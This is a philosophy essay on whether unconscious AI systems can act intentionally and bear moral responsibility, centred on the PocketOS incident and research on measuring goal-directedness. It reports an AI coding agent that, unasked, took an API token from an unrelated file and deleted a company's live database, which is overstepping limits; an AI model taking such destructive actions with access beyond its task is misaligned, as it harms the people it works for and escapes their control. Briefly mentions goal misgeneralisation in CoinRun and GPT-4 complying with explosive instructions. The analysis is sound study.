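# Treating Unconscious AI Systems as Agents: Moral Responsibility and the Description of AI Outputs

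## What does it mean to call an unconscious AI system an agent?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by sending commands to other software as well as by producing text. Engineers, journalists and the companies that sell these programs describe them in words normally used for people, saying that an agent decides, refuses, lies or goes rogue. Many people who talk this way also think the programs have no experiences. Philosophers ask whether something without experiences could really act or deserve blame. Courts, companies and customers have a related problem, which is deciding who is responsible when such a program does damage. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether any AI system is conscious, but the question here is what follows if none is.

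### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation software, mainly for car rental firms. In April 2026 it stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code using Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next as something the agent did.

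On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own initiative to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent the command, and nine seconds later the live production database was gone. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, saying that it had guessed, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given.

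People's decisions and system settings can also explain what happened that afternoon. PocketOS had created a token for adding and removing web domains, but the token had authority over the whole Railway account, and PocketOS had left it in a file the coding tool could access. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the channel that programs use, deleted at once. Deleting the volume also made its backups unavailable to PocketOS, and the latest copy the company could restore by itself was three months old. No person had to approve the command before it ran. A language model produced a line of text containing a deletion request, and Railway's servers executed it as they would any request with a valid token.

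Railway had restored the data by Sunday, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Some details are still disputed. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but he conceded that Railway's own token-creation flow did not make the choice obvious. The programming site The Daily WTF tried the flow and reported in *empty pockets* that even the narrowest token could delete volumes in the environment it covered, so a better choice of token might not have saved the database.

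The two accounts are consistent. They differ in which event is the subject of the sentence and in where the explanation stops. Most of the people involved combined them. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had "decided to call a legacy endpoint", and in the same sentence mentioned the token's excessive permissions and the lack of a delay on deletions. Crane described his agent as having "decided" and "confessed", but blamed Cursor and Railway for the failure.

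### Consciousness, agency and moral standing

Calling a system "unconscious" can mean that it lacks phenomenal consciousness or that it lacks access consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines phenomenal consciousness as the subjective feel of experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. A state is access conscious if its contents are available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not it comes with any feeling. Philosophers illustrate the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away without feeling pain.

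An unconscious AI system here means one that lacks phenomenal consciousness. It may still have something like access consciousness. For example, once the PocketOS agent had read the token from the file, the agent could use it to compose the next command. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency, so the interesting dispute is about whether phenomenal consciousness is necessary too.

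To call something an agent is to say that it acts, rather than merely behaving as a volcano does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List says that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, have states that set goals for how things should be, and be able to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. So do many animals and, in List's view, well-organised corporations and sophisticated AI systems.

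Being a moral agent requires more than being an agent. Semler's moral agent can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents because they do not yet have concepts such as moral wrongness. They are still moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) describes moral patients as those on the receiving end of moral treatment. An entity can also be a moral agent without being a moral patient. List argues that a corporation can be a responsible agent without experiences of its own, and would consider a stronger moral status for AI systems only if they became phenomenally conscious. Someone can therefore think that an unconscious program could be a moral agent without accepting that anyone could wrong it.

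### What "the AI decided" can mean

A speaker who says that the PocketOS agent decided to delete the volume may mean it literally. The claim is then that the system represented the mismatch as a problem, had the goal of getting past it, and issued the command because of those two states. List, a realist about agency, thinks such a claim is true or false of the system itself, and that our success in interpreting the system as an agent is only evidence that it is one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) supports the literal reading for language agents, which are programs that keep their plans and beliefs as sentences and act on them. It argues that such systems can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it ties belief to the kind of internal workings found in human psychology, and a language agent is built very differently. The literal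 reading doesn't require the system to have felt anything, though whether intention requires feeling is a question for theories of intentional action.

The same words may instead express a way of predicting the system, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, works out what it ought to do given those, and expects it to do that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, holds that this strategy involves no metaphysical commitment and establishes at most an "as-if" agency. But List quotes Dennett himself as holding that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the stance is an intentional system by definition. For Dennett, then, if treating a thing as an agent yields enough good predictions, it is an agent.

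The PocketOS case is mixed evidence for the usefulness of the stance. In hindsight, the stance makes the deletion understandable, because a system that wanted to clear an obstacle, had a working token and believed the volume was a test copy might well delete it. A complete account of the arithmetic inside the model would also explain the command, but no one could use it. Yet nobody at PocketOS foresaw the deletion, and anyone who pictured the agent as a sensible junior colleague would have expected it to stop and ask. Abdelwahab notes that, unlike such a colleague, an agent often misunderstands the difference between staging and production and tends to keep going after a mistake. Predictions made from the stance are only as good as the beliefs and goals attributed to the system, and in this case it was wrong to attribute those of a human employee.

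Finally, "decided" may be a figure of speech. List gives the example of someone who says that Microsoft intends to raise its profits and means only that its managers do. In the PocketOS case, "the agent decided" would be short for something like "the command came out of the model, and no person had asked for it". If the longer version loses nothing, "decided" is only a figure of speech. The Daily WTF puts the word in quotation marks and describes the model as a statistical device for producing plausible text. Abdelwahab switches readings within a paragraph, writing first that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and then that a next-word predictor will do what a next-word predictor does.

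A speaker who calls an AI system an agent only as a figure of speech cannot use that description to justify blaming it. Someone who uses "decided" as shorthand and then faults the system for a bad decision has switched to the literal reading without arguing for it.

### Causation, liability and three senses of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "decided". Sometimes it only means "was a cause of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that there was no reason to expect, and who may not be to blame for it. In this causal sense, the agent was responsible for the PocketOS deletion, and so were the stored token and the API that deleted without delay.

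Legal liability, a duty to pay for or repair harm, is also separate. Under strict liability, which List suggests for some uses of AI, the owner or operator of a system would have to pay for the damage it causes even if nobody could show intention or negligence. A court could order this payment without finding that the owner or operator had behaved badly.

Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that moral responsibility comes in three kinds. An action is attributable to an agent when it belongs to the agent and reflects what the agent is like. An agent is answerable for an action when others can ask what reasons the agent took to justify it. An agent is accountable when others may blame it, sanction it or demand repair. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) turns these into three questions: who made the decision, who can explain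 or justify it, and who is to be blamed? In the PocketOS case, these questions might have different answers. One could attribute the choice of command to the AI agent, ask Railway to justify an API that deleted without delay, and blame whoever left the token in the file.

Smith (2012) rejects Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility and argues that answerability is the only one. On this view, holding someone responsible for something means treating it as something they can sensibly be asked to justify, which is why nobody is responsible for their height. Accountability is answerability for breaking an obligation to others, and attributability without answerability is not responsibility. Smith's example of the latter is a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who cannot leave the house for fear of contamination. We do not call this person a coward, even though the fear explains much of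 how they act.

If Shoemaker is right, one might call the PocketOS agent reckless to describe how it is disposed to act, and leave open whether it owes anyone reasons. If Smith is right, calling it reckless presupposes that it can be asked to justify itself. Crane did ask, and the agent produced a reply, but it is answerable in Smith's sense only if the deletion reflected its own judgment about what counted in favour of deleting. The Daily WTF argues that the reply was not an explanation, because the model would confess to killing Kennedy with the right prompting, and it could list the rules it had broken only because they were in the text it was processing.

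### From "it acted" to "it is to blame"

Even if the literal reading is correct and the agent did decide to delete the volume, it is to blame only if it meets the conditions of moral responsibility. A toddler who pressed the delete key would also have acted, and so would a dog that destroyed the backup drive, but neither would be to blame.

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition and the epistemic condition. The first requires that the agent had enough control over what it did, and the second that it knew, or was suitably aware of, what it was doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces the pair to Aristotle. List's account adds moral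 agency as a separate condition, meaning the capacity to judge options as right or wrong and to respond to that judgment. Ordinary discussions of blame can leave this condition out because they concern normal adults, but it is the one most in doubt for an AI system.

In an influential account by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, control depends on whether the process that produced an action was the agent's own and was responsive to reasons, so that it would have produced something else had there been sufficient reason to do otherwise. The agent must show an intelligible pattern of recognising reasons, including moral ones, across many actual and hypothetical cases, so a single failure shows little about whether it has control. The PocketOS agent was under an instruction never to issue destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it issued one. However, the instruction as quoted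 in the agent's reply mentions only commands to git, the program that keeps versions of code. To learn whether the agent has control in this sense, one would have to vary the reasons and see whether its conduct changed with them.

Whether someone meets the knowledge condition depends on how we describe the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, who presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. John knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is throwing Mary to the floor, and to be blamed for her broken arm he would have to be aware of something closer to the second. According to its own reply, the PocketOS agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, the agent knew that it was deleting a volume but not that it was deleting a company's live bookings. If The Daily WTF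 is right about such replies, the reply is not evidence of what the agent took itself to be doing, and its guilty tone cannot show that the agent met the knowledge condition.

Blaming the people requires the same premise. Crane stored the token, but says that PocketOS had no idea the token could delete anything. Such ignorance is an excuse only if it is not itself blameworthy. John has a weaker excuse if he threw away the instruction booklet unread, and The Daily WTF makes much the same complaint about PocketOS, which had not taken in what Railway's documentation said about backups. Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is culpable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a strict view on which ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person consciously believed to be wrong at the time. Few people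 who skip a page of documentation believe they are doing wrong, so on this view PocketOS probably would not be to blame for the oversight. Other philosophers think ignorance is culpable if the person could have known better.

If an AI agent cannot be blamed, the blame does not automatically pass to people. List compares designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. On List's account, people are responsible for an AI system's conduct only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway each had some such role in the deletion. Their shares of the blame may not add up to all the blame that seems fitting, which is the problem of the responsibility gap.

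## Can a system without consciousness act intentionally?

On the standard philosophical theory of action, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. A man who raises his arm to stop a taxi acts intentionally, unlike one whose arm jerks up in a spasm. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like one that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) takes from the philosophical literature. Louis plans to kill his uncle. On the drive to his uncle's house he becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis's desire helped to cause the death, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally, because the desire caused it by making him nervous rather than by leading him to carry out his plan.

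The theory does not include experience among its conditions for intentional action, so a system without consciousness could act intentionally if it could have beliefs, desires or intentions without feeling anything.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions without feeling

Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions don't have to be felt. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. When Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention itself has no feel. If intending means having a plan, it has more to do with working out how to achieve a goal than with experience.

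Desire is the hardest case because some theories define wanting something as enjoying the thought of getting it or enjoying getting it. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is separate from the desire, as any effect is separate from its cause. This reply is weaker against a theory that equates wanting with pleasant anticipation, since the anticipation comes before the satisfaction. But the more popular view, which goes back to David Hume, defines desire without reference to feeling, as a state that combines with belief to produce action.

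Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, however. Their cases show that a particular belief or desire can work without being felt, but a critic could accept this and still deny that something with no experiences at all could believe anything. Semler answers this critic by appealing to the main theories of belief. One says that believing something means having an internal representation of it, another that it means behaving in a suitable pattern, and a third that it means being in a state with the right causal links to inputs, behaviour and other states. None of them requires experience, so the critic would have to reject all three.

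Some people who deny that AI systems are agents agree with Semler on this point. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current systems lack even basic agency, but it attributes basic agency to a bacterium swimming towards food, which presumably experiences nothing. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) disagrees and lists a moment of conscious decision among the requirements of agency. That requirement would exclude much human action. Drivers brake and steer without being aware of each movement, and we still say they are driving.

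### Treating something as an agent and being one

Dennett's intentional stance is a way to identify agents without checking whether they have feelings. In his example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is under threat. We don't predict the solar system or a volcano this way, because physics gives better predictions.

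Dennett counts such predictive success as agency itself, whereas List treats it as evidence that a system meets his three conditions (representations, goals and the capacity to act on both). List applies these conditions to both corporations and AI systems. A firm, for example, gathers information about its market, has targets, and hires, buys and sells accordingly. He describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social organisation instead of electronics.

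List argues from two premises that corporate agency is real and not just a manner of speaking. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of how some organisations behave without treating them as agents. Economists, for instance, model firms as rational actors, and he remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human does. The second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has the property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason.

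The argument supports attributing agency only to AI systems whose behaviour we cannot explain equally well without mentioning goals. A robotic floor cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall would not qualify. Harder cases require a way to compare explanations that mention goals with those that don't.

### A goal or a fixed rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. In the paper, a device description treats a system as following a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent description treats it as pursuing a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while a goal of reaching the ground leaves that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat the room when it is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting".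 The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is easier to describe as an agent, because its rule is an enormous list of numbers, while its goal is to win at Go. Yet the network only turns board positions into moves, so a system can be an input-output function and still be best described as an agent.

The observer in the calculation considers many possible rules and many possible goals, and works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each group. If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two groups, Bayes' rule gives:

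P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the behaviour has a probability of 0.02 if the system is an agent and 0.001 if it is a device. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the system is an agent is now 0.02 ÷ 0.021, or about 0.95. This result depends heavily on the starting probability. An observer who began by giving "agent" a probability of 0.01 would reach only about 0.17 from the same behaviour.

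Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the balloons, while a device's possible rules chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than a hundred million to one for "device". When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 900 to one for "agent". The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, even though an onlooker might have said the triangle wanted to avoid them.

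The answer also depends on the observer's assumptions. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called it a device, while one who allowed for such changes would have called it an agent. In another test, the triangle moved at random, and the method gave a probability of 0.92 for "device" although both explanations fitted badly, because it only calculates which of the two fits better.

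Orseau and colleagues accept that their method's result depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trace this to the intentional stance, according to which there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is a goal-directed agent. They also note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

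### How strongly a system pursues a goal

A probability of being an agent does not tell us how closely a system sticks to a particular goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this by asking how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has the goal than by guessing at random. In simplified notation, the goal-directedness of a system's behaviour π towards a goal U is:

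G(π, U) = max over p in P(U) of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here d is the action the system takes, s is what it observes, and n is the number of actions available to it. The sum runs over its decisions, and E is an average over its actual behavior. P(U) is a set of predictions, one for each level of success at U, from complete failure to perfection. Each prediction is as random as possible given its level of success, so a system that performs poorly can still count as pursuing the goal. The measure uses the prediction that best fits the system's behavior.

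Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 on average and a random guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. If it always moves towards the cheese, its goal-directedness is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that cannot affect the goal, however well things turn out for it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

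The result of this measure depends on where one looks for the goal, a weakness that becomes clear with language models. If one allows odd enough goals, any system that always responds in the same way to the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. One has to score it on some effect of the text, such as whether a file still exists or whether a user has changed their mind.

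Performance can also be low because a system lacks ability and not because it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score its abilities allow − random score)

Researchers gave language models tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement was noisy. The researchers first tested how well a model could estimate one block's height as a separate task, then used the result to calculate how well it could do on the whole task. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Telling them to try hard helped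 only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But with this method we can say that a system could have done better and did not, as we often say of people, without assuming anything about whether it felt reluctant.

### Aims and side effects

A system that pursues goals does not necessarily intend every result of its actions. Ward and colleagues say that an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been certain to produce that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not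 intend to destroy it.

In the formal version, an agent following policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

U is what the agent values, and Y must contain nothing unnecessary. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40. Burning the garage gives him 60 and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the payment is guaranteed, leaving the garage alone gives him 100, which is more than 60, so the condition holds. If only the destruction of the car is guaranteed, leaving the garage alone still gives him 0, so the condition fails. The full definition also restricts Y to the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring it about. The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent, but not the broader notion on which people also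 intend the almost certain side effects of their actions.

An observer rarely knows what an AI system values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, which is to fix the outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. In one case, other researchers had trained a program on the video game CoinRun, in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. When they put the coin in front of the program, it still carried on to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level and did not intend to get the coin.

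To apply the test to the PocketOS deletion, one could rerun the task and tell the agent that someone had already fixed the credential mismatch. If it then left the storage volume alone, this would be evidence that it had deleted the volume to fix the mismatch. One could also tell it that the live database would be lost whatever it did. If it still sent the deletion command, losing the database was not its aim.

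With language models, though, the experimenter usually fixes an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence may change other things as well. Ward and colleagues found this problem with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the word "C-4" alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The behavioural test is guaranteed to match the original definition only for a system that always does what best serves its goals, however the situation changes, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues think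 GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be useful, but they say it is unclear how far language models fit this description.

### Looking inside a language model agent

Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system meets List's first condition, which is about the system's internal states. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with a search for internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square through mazes written out as text.

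The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes, as one would expect of a system with limited ability. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular mazes. When it needed a key to open a door that blocked its way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Someone who assumed that the model's only goal was the one in its instructions would not have predicted this.

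Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small programs, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. List's literal reading of agency requires this kind of evidence.

Evidence from probes is not conclusive, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes this point but also describes an experiment that goes further. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered the representation, the model's moves changed, so the model was using it.

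Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that behavioural tests or probes can measure goals objectively. They think the results show only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask what it would take for a mouse running down a corridor towards a piece of cheese to have the goal of eating it. The mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour would fit all three. If a second mouse wants the cheese too, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

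These difficulties are just as serious for people. A man walking to the fridge may want that cheese, any cheese or just something to do, and two people competing for a job have to guess at each other's plans. We don't conclude that they have no goals. Dennett also holds that being an agent consists in fitting a useful model of this kind. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is a reason to distrust precise scores and very specific descriptions of a system's goal, but it applies no more to unconscious machines than to people.

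### Goals set from outside

A more common objection is that the goals of AI systems are not their own. Rehak says that these systems get their "intentions" from outside and are tools for other people's purposes. Formosa and colleagues argue that a bacterium adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive, whereas an AI system optimises what its designers specified.

The CoinRun program is a counterexample to part of this. Its designers rewarded it for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level. People had set the training and the reward, yet nobody had chosen the goal that best explained the program's behaviour.

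Even if an AI system's goal comes from outside, the system may still act intentionally. An assistant who books a flight on her manager's instructions does so intentionally. People get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, and corporations get theirs from founders and shareholders. Formosa and colleagues themselves compare AI systems to people whose values come from oppressive socialisation. Such people may lack full autonomy, in the sense of living by values they have examined and accepted, but they still cook dinner and go to work intentionally. The comparison supports the claim that AI systems are not autonomous, but it counts against the stronger claim that they are not agents.

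Formosa and colleagues also say that language models do not learn from experience as they run. A man with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories, but he can still act intentionally during a conversation or a walk to the shop. Similarly, the PocketOS agent changed course when it encountered the credential mismatch.

The contrast with the bacterium can also be taken to mean that only a living thing with a body to maintain can be an agent. This version excludes no humans, but it does seem to exclude corporations, which have no bodies apart from those of their members. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why economists do so well by treating firms as agents. Those who answer that corporate agency is only a useful fiction should say the same about AI systems, because they also have no living body to maintain, a reason that has nothing to do with consciousness.

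### Sampling, choosing and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his objection on how language models produce text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling procedure then picks one, often partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that this randomness makes an output unpredictable without making it anyone's choice, even though the process can look like choosing among alternatives. Rehak adds that the randomness is a design decision by the developers.

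They are right about randomness, but the case for agency does not depend on it. Developers can remove the randomness, without changing anything else, by setting a model always to pick the most probable token. Randomness does not rule out agency either. Someone who cannot decide between two restaurants and tosses a coin still goes to dinner intentionally. The evidence for agency is how the probabilities change with the situation and the goal, as when the model in the maze experiment went to get the key because a door was in its way.

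Keshet expects this reply and extends the argument to models that reason at length before answering. These models may generate several solutions and keep the most frequent or most probable one, but he says that this is statistical selection, not weighing reasons. Corporate directors may each have weighed reasons before voting, so a board that settles a question by counting votes is not a clear counterexample. As Semler points out, corporations are not conscious as groups but have conscious members, so they cannot show that agency is possible without any consciousness.

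Humans are a better test, because no single neuron weighs reasons, and a description of a brain in terms of cells and chemicals would not include reasons either. If describing the mechanism were enough to show that a system does not deliberate, it would also show that people do not. Keshet therefore needs another difference between the person and the model, which he says is commitment.

Keshet's full argument is that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself, and that such an agent must meet two conditions. Its states must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning they are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own. A person's thought about a dog they see in the yard has intrinsic intentionality, but a thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks the outputs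 of language models are like the thermometer reading, and he concludes that the models cannot be morally responsible.

If a state is about something "for the agent itself" only when the agent experiences it as meaningful, then the argument assumes that consciousness is necessary, which is the point in dispute. If it is enough that the system uses the state to guide what it does, the Othello model seems to qualify, because changing its representation of the board changed its moves, while the thermometer does not, because it does nothing with its reading.

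Corporations are also a problem for Keshet's first condition. A company's contracts and policies mean something only because people interpret them, yet we hold companies to their contracts. Keshet could answer that a company's commitments get their meaning from the minds of its members, but this raises the question of why an AI system could not get meaning from the minds of its developers and users. List's account suggests that the cases differ because members make up a corporation, whereas developers usually only cause an AI system to exist. Because of this difference, someone can consistently accept corporate agents and reject artificial ones.

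The second condition is too strict for intentional action in general. A toddler reaching for a biscuit acts intentionally before she can think of herself as responsible for the action. The condition is more plausible as a requirement for moral responsibility, which is how Keshet uses it.

A related worry is that language models lack lasting commitments. This objection does not exclude humans or corporations, since a person keeps many of the same values from one day to the next, and a corporation has a charter and standing policies. A language model can take up very different goals depending on its prompt. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. Nothing suggests that it had this goal before or afterwards. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a similar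 concern that a model can answer moral questions from several incompatible perspectives and may have no stable moral view of its own.

The worry is a good reason to be careful about what to call the agent. It is hard to say what GPT-4 intends in general, but much easier to say what it intends in a given conversation, with its instructions in place. In the PocketOS case, the best candidate is likewise the running system, made up of the model, its instructions, its tools and the record of what it had done so far. That system may have had an intention that lasted only as long as the task. Such an intention is still an intention, but it gives critics less basis for treating the system like a person with a lasting character.

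### What one may infer from calling it an agent

Attributing an intention to an AI system helps people predict what it will do. If the PocketOS agent meant to clear the credential mismatch, it would probably have left the volume alone had the credentials worked. It might also have looked for another way to clear the mismatch if Railway had rejected the deletion command. An engineer would therefore limit what the agent could access, and would not rely on blocking one command. The attribution also explains why the deletion happened when it did, and distinguishes what the agent was trying to do from the damage it caused in pursuing it. Like any predictions from past behaviour, predictions based on the attributed intention may fail in circumstances unlike those in which people have observed the system.

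None of these uses depends on whether the agent felt anything, understood why deleting a company's bookings would be wrong, or could have held back for that reason, as a moral agent could. On List's conditions, a mouse that runs towards cheese also acts intentionally, but nobody thinks this is enough to make it responsible for taking the cheese.

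## Does moral responsibility require consciousness?

A mouse is blameless because it cannot act for moral reasons, and philosophers disagree about whether all unconscious AI systems are blameless too. Some of those who think they are argue that nothing can act for a moral reason unless it can feel, while others on the same side argue that blaming something makes sense only if it can feel guilt or shame.

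### The case for requiring feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines beings that give to charity, betray friends and threaten strangers just as humans do, but feel no pleasure, pain, guilt or sympathy. Algorithms partly resemble them, since they affect who gets hired or jailed and feel nothing about it. The argument that neither can be morally responsible goes roughly like this:

1. An entity is morally responsible only if it can act for moral reasons.
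2. An entity can act for moral reasons only if it values something.
3. An entity that cannot feel cannot value anything.
4. Therefore, an entity that cannot feel cannot be morally responsible.

Véliz uses "feeling" to mean at least the capacity for pleasure and pain, which requires more than phenomenal consciousness. A being that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but still fail the test.

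The second premise is that a moral agent's reasons are things that matter to it. Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. On Véliz's view, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. The third premise draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move us to act morally without passions. When we think about injuring someone, we remember what pain is like, and we flinch. A machine without such memories could store a list of "values" and a numerical weight for each, but nothing on the list would matter to it. People can sympathise with someone without having felt the same pain, as when someone who has never given birth sympathises with a woman in labour.

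Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the conventional view that moral agents can choose their acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks that each of these abilities, including the deliberation and understanding they involve, presupposes consciousness, even though the conventional criteria don't mention it.

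Rodogno makes a similar claim about the concept of moral wrongness. According to Semler, Rodogno holds that we can use this concept correctly only if we understand when certain emotions are appropriate, and that this requires having moral emotions ourselves. The analogy is a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequency of anything she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she would not grasp why people find some colours calming, because that depends on how the colours look.

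### Semler's four capacities

Semler tests whether moral agency requires consciousness by asking whether an unconscious being could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires. Some philosophers, such as Floridi and Sanders with their "mindless morality", have allowed for unconscious moral agents by weakening the criteria for moral agency, but Semler uses the stricter, traditional criteria.

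The first capacity is intentional action, which on the standard theory requires only suitable beliefs, desires and intentions. We hold drivers responsible for running a red light while daydreaming. This counts against the possible objection that moral agents must act consciously as well as intentionally, since that would imply that these drivers did not exercise moral agency.

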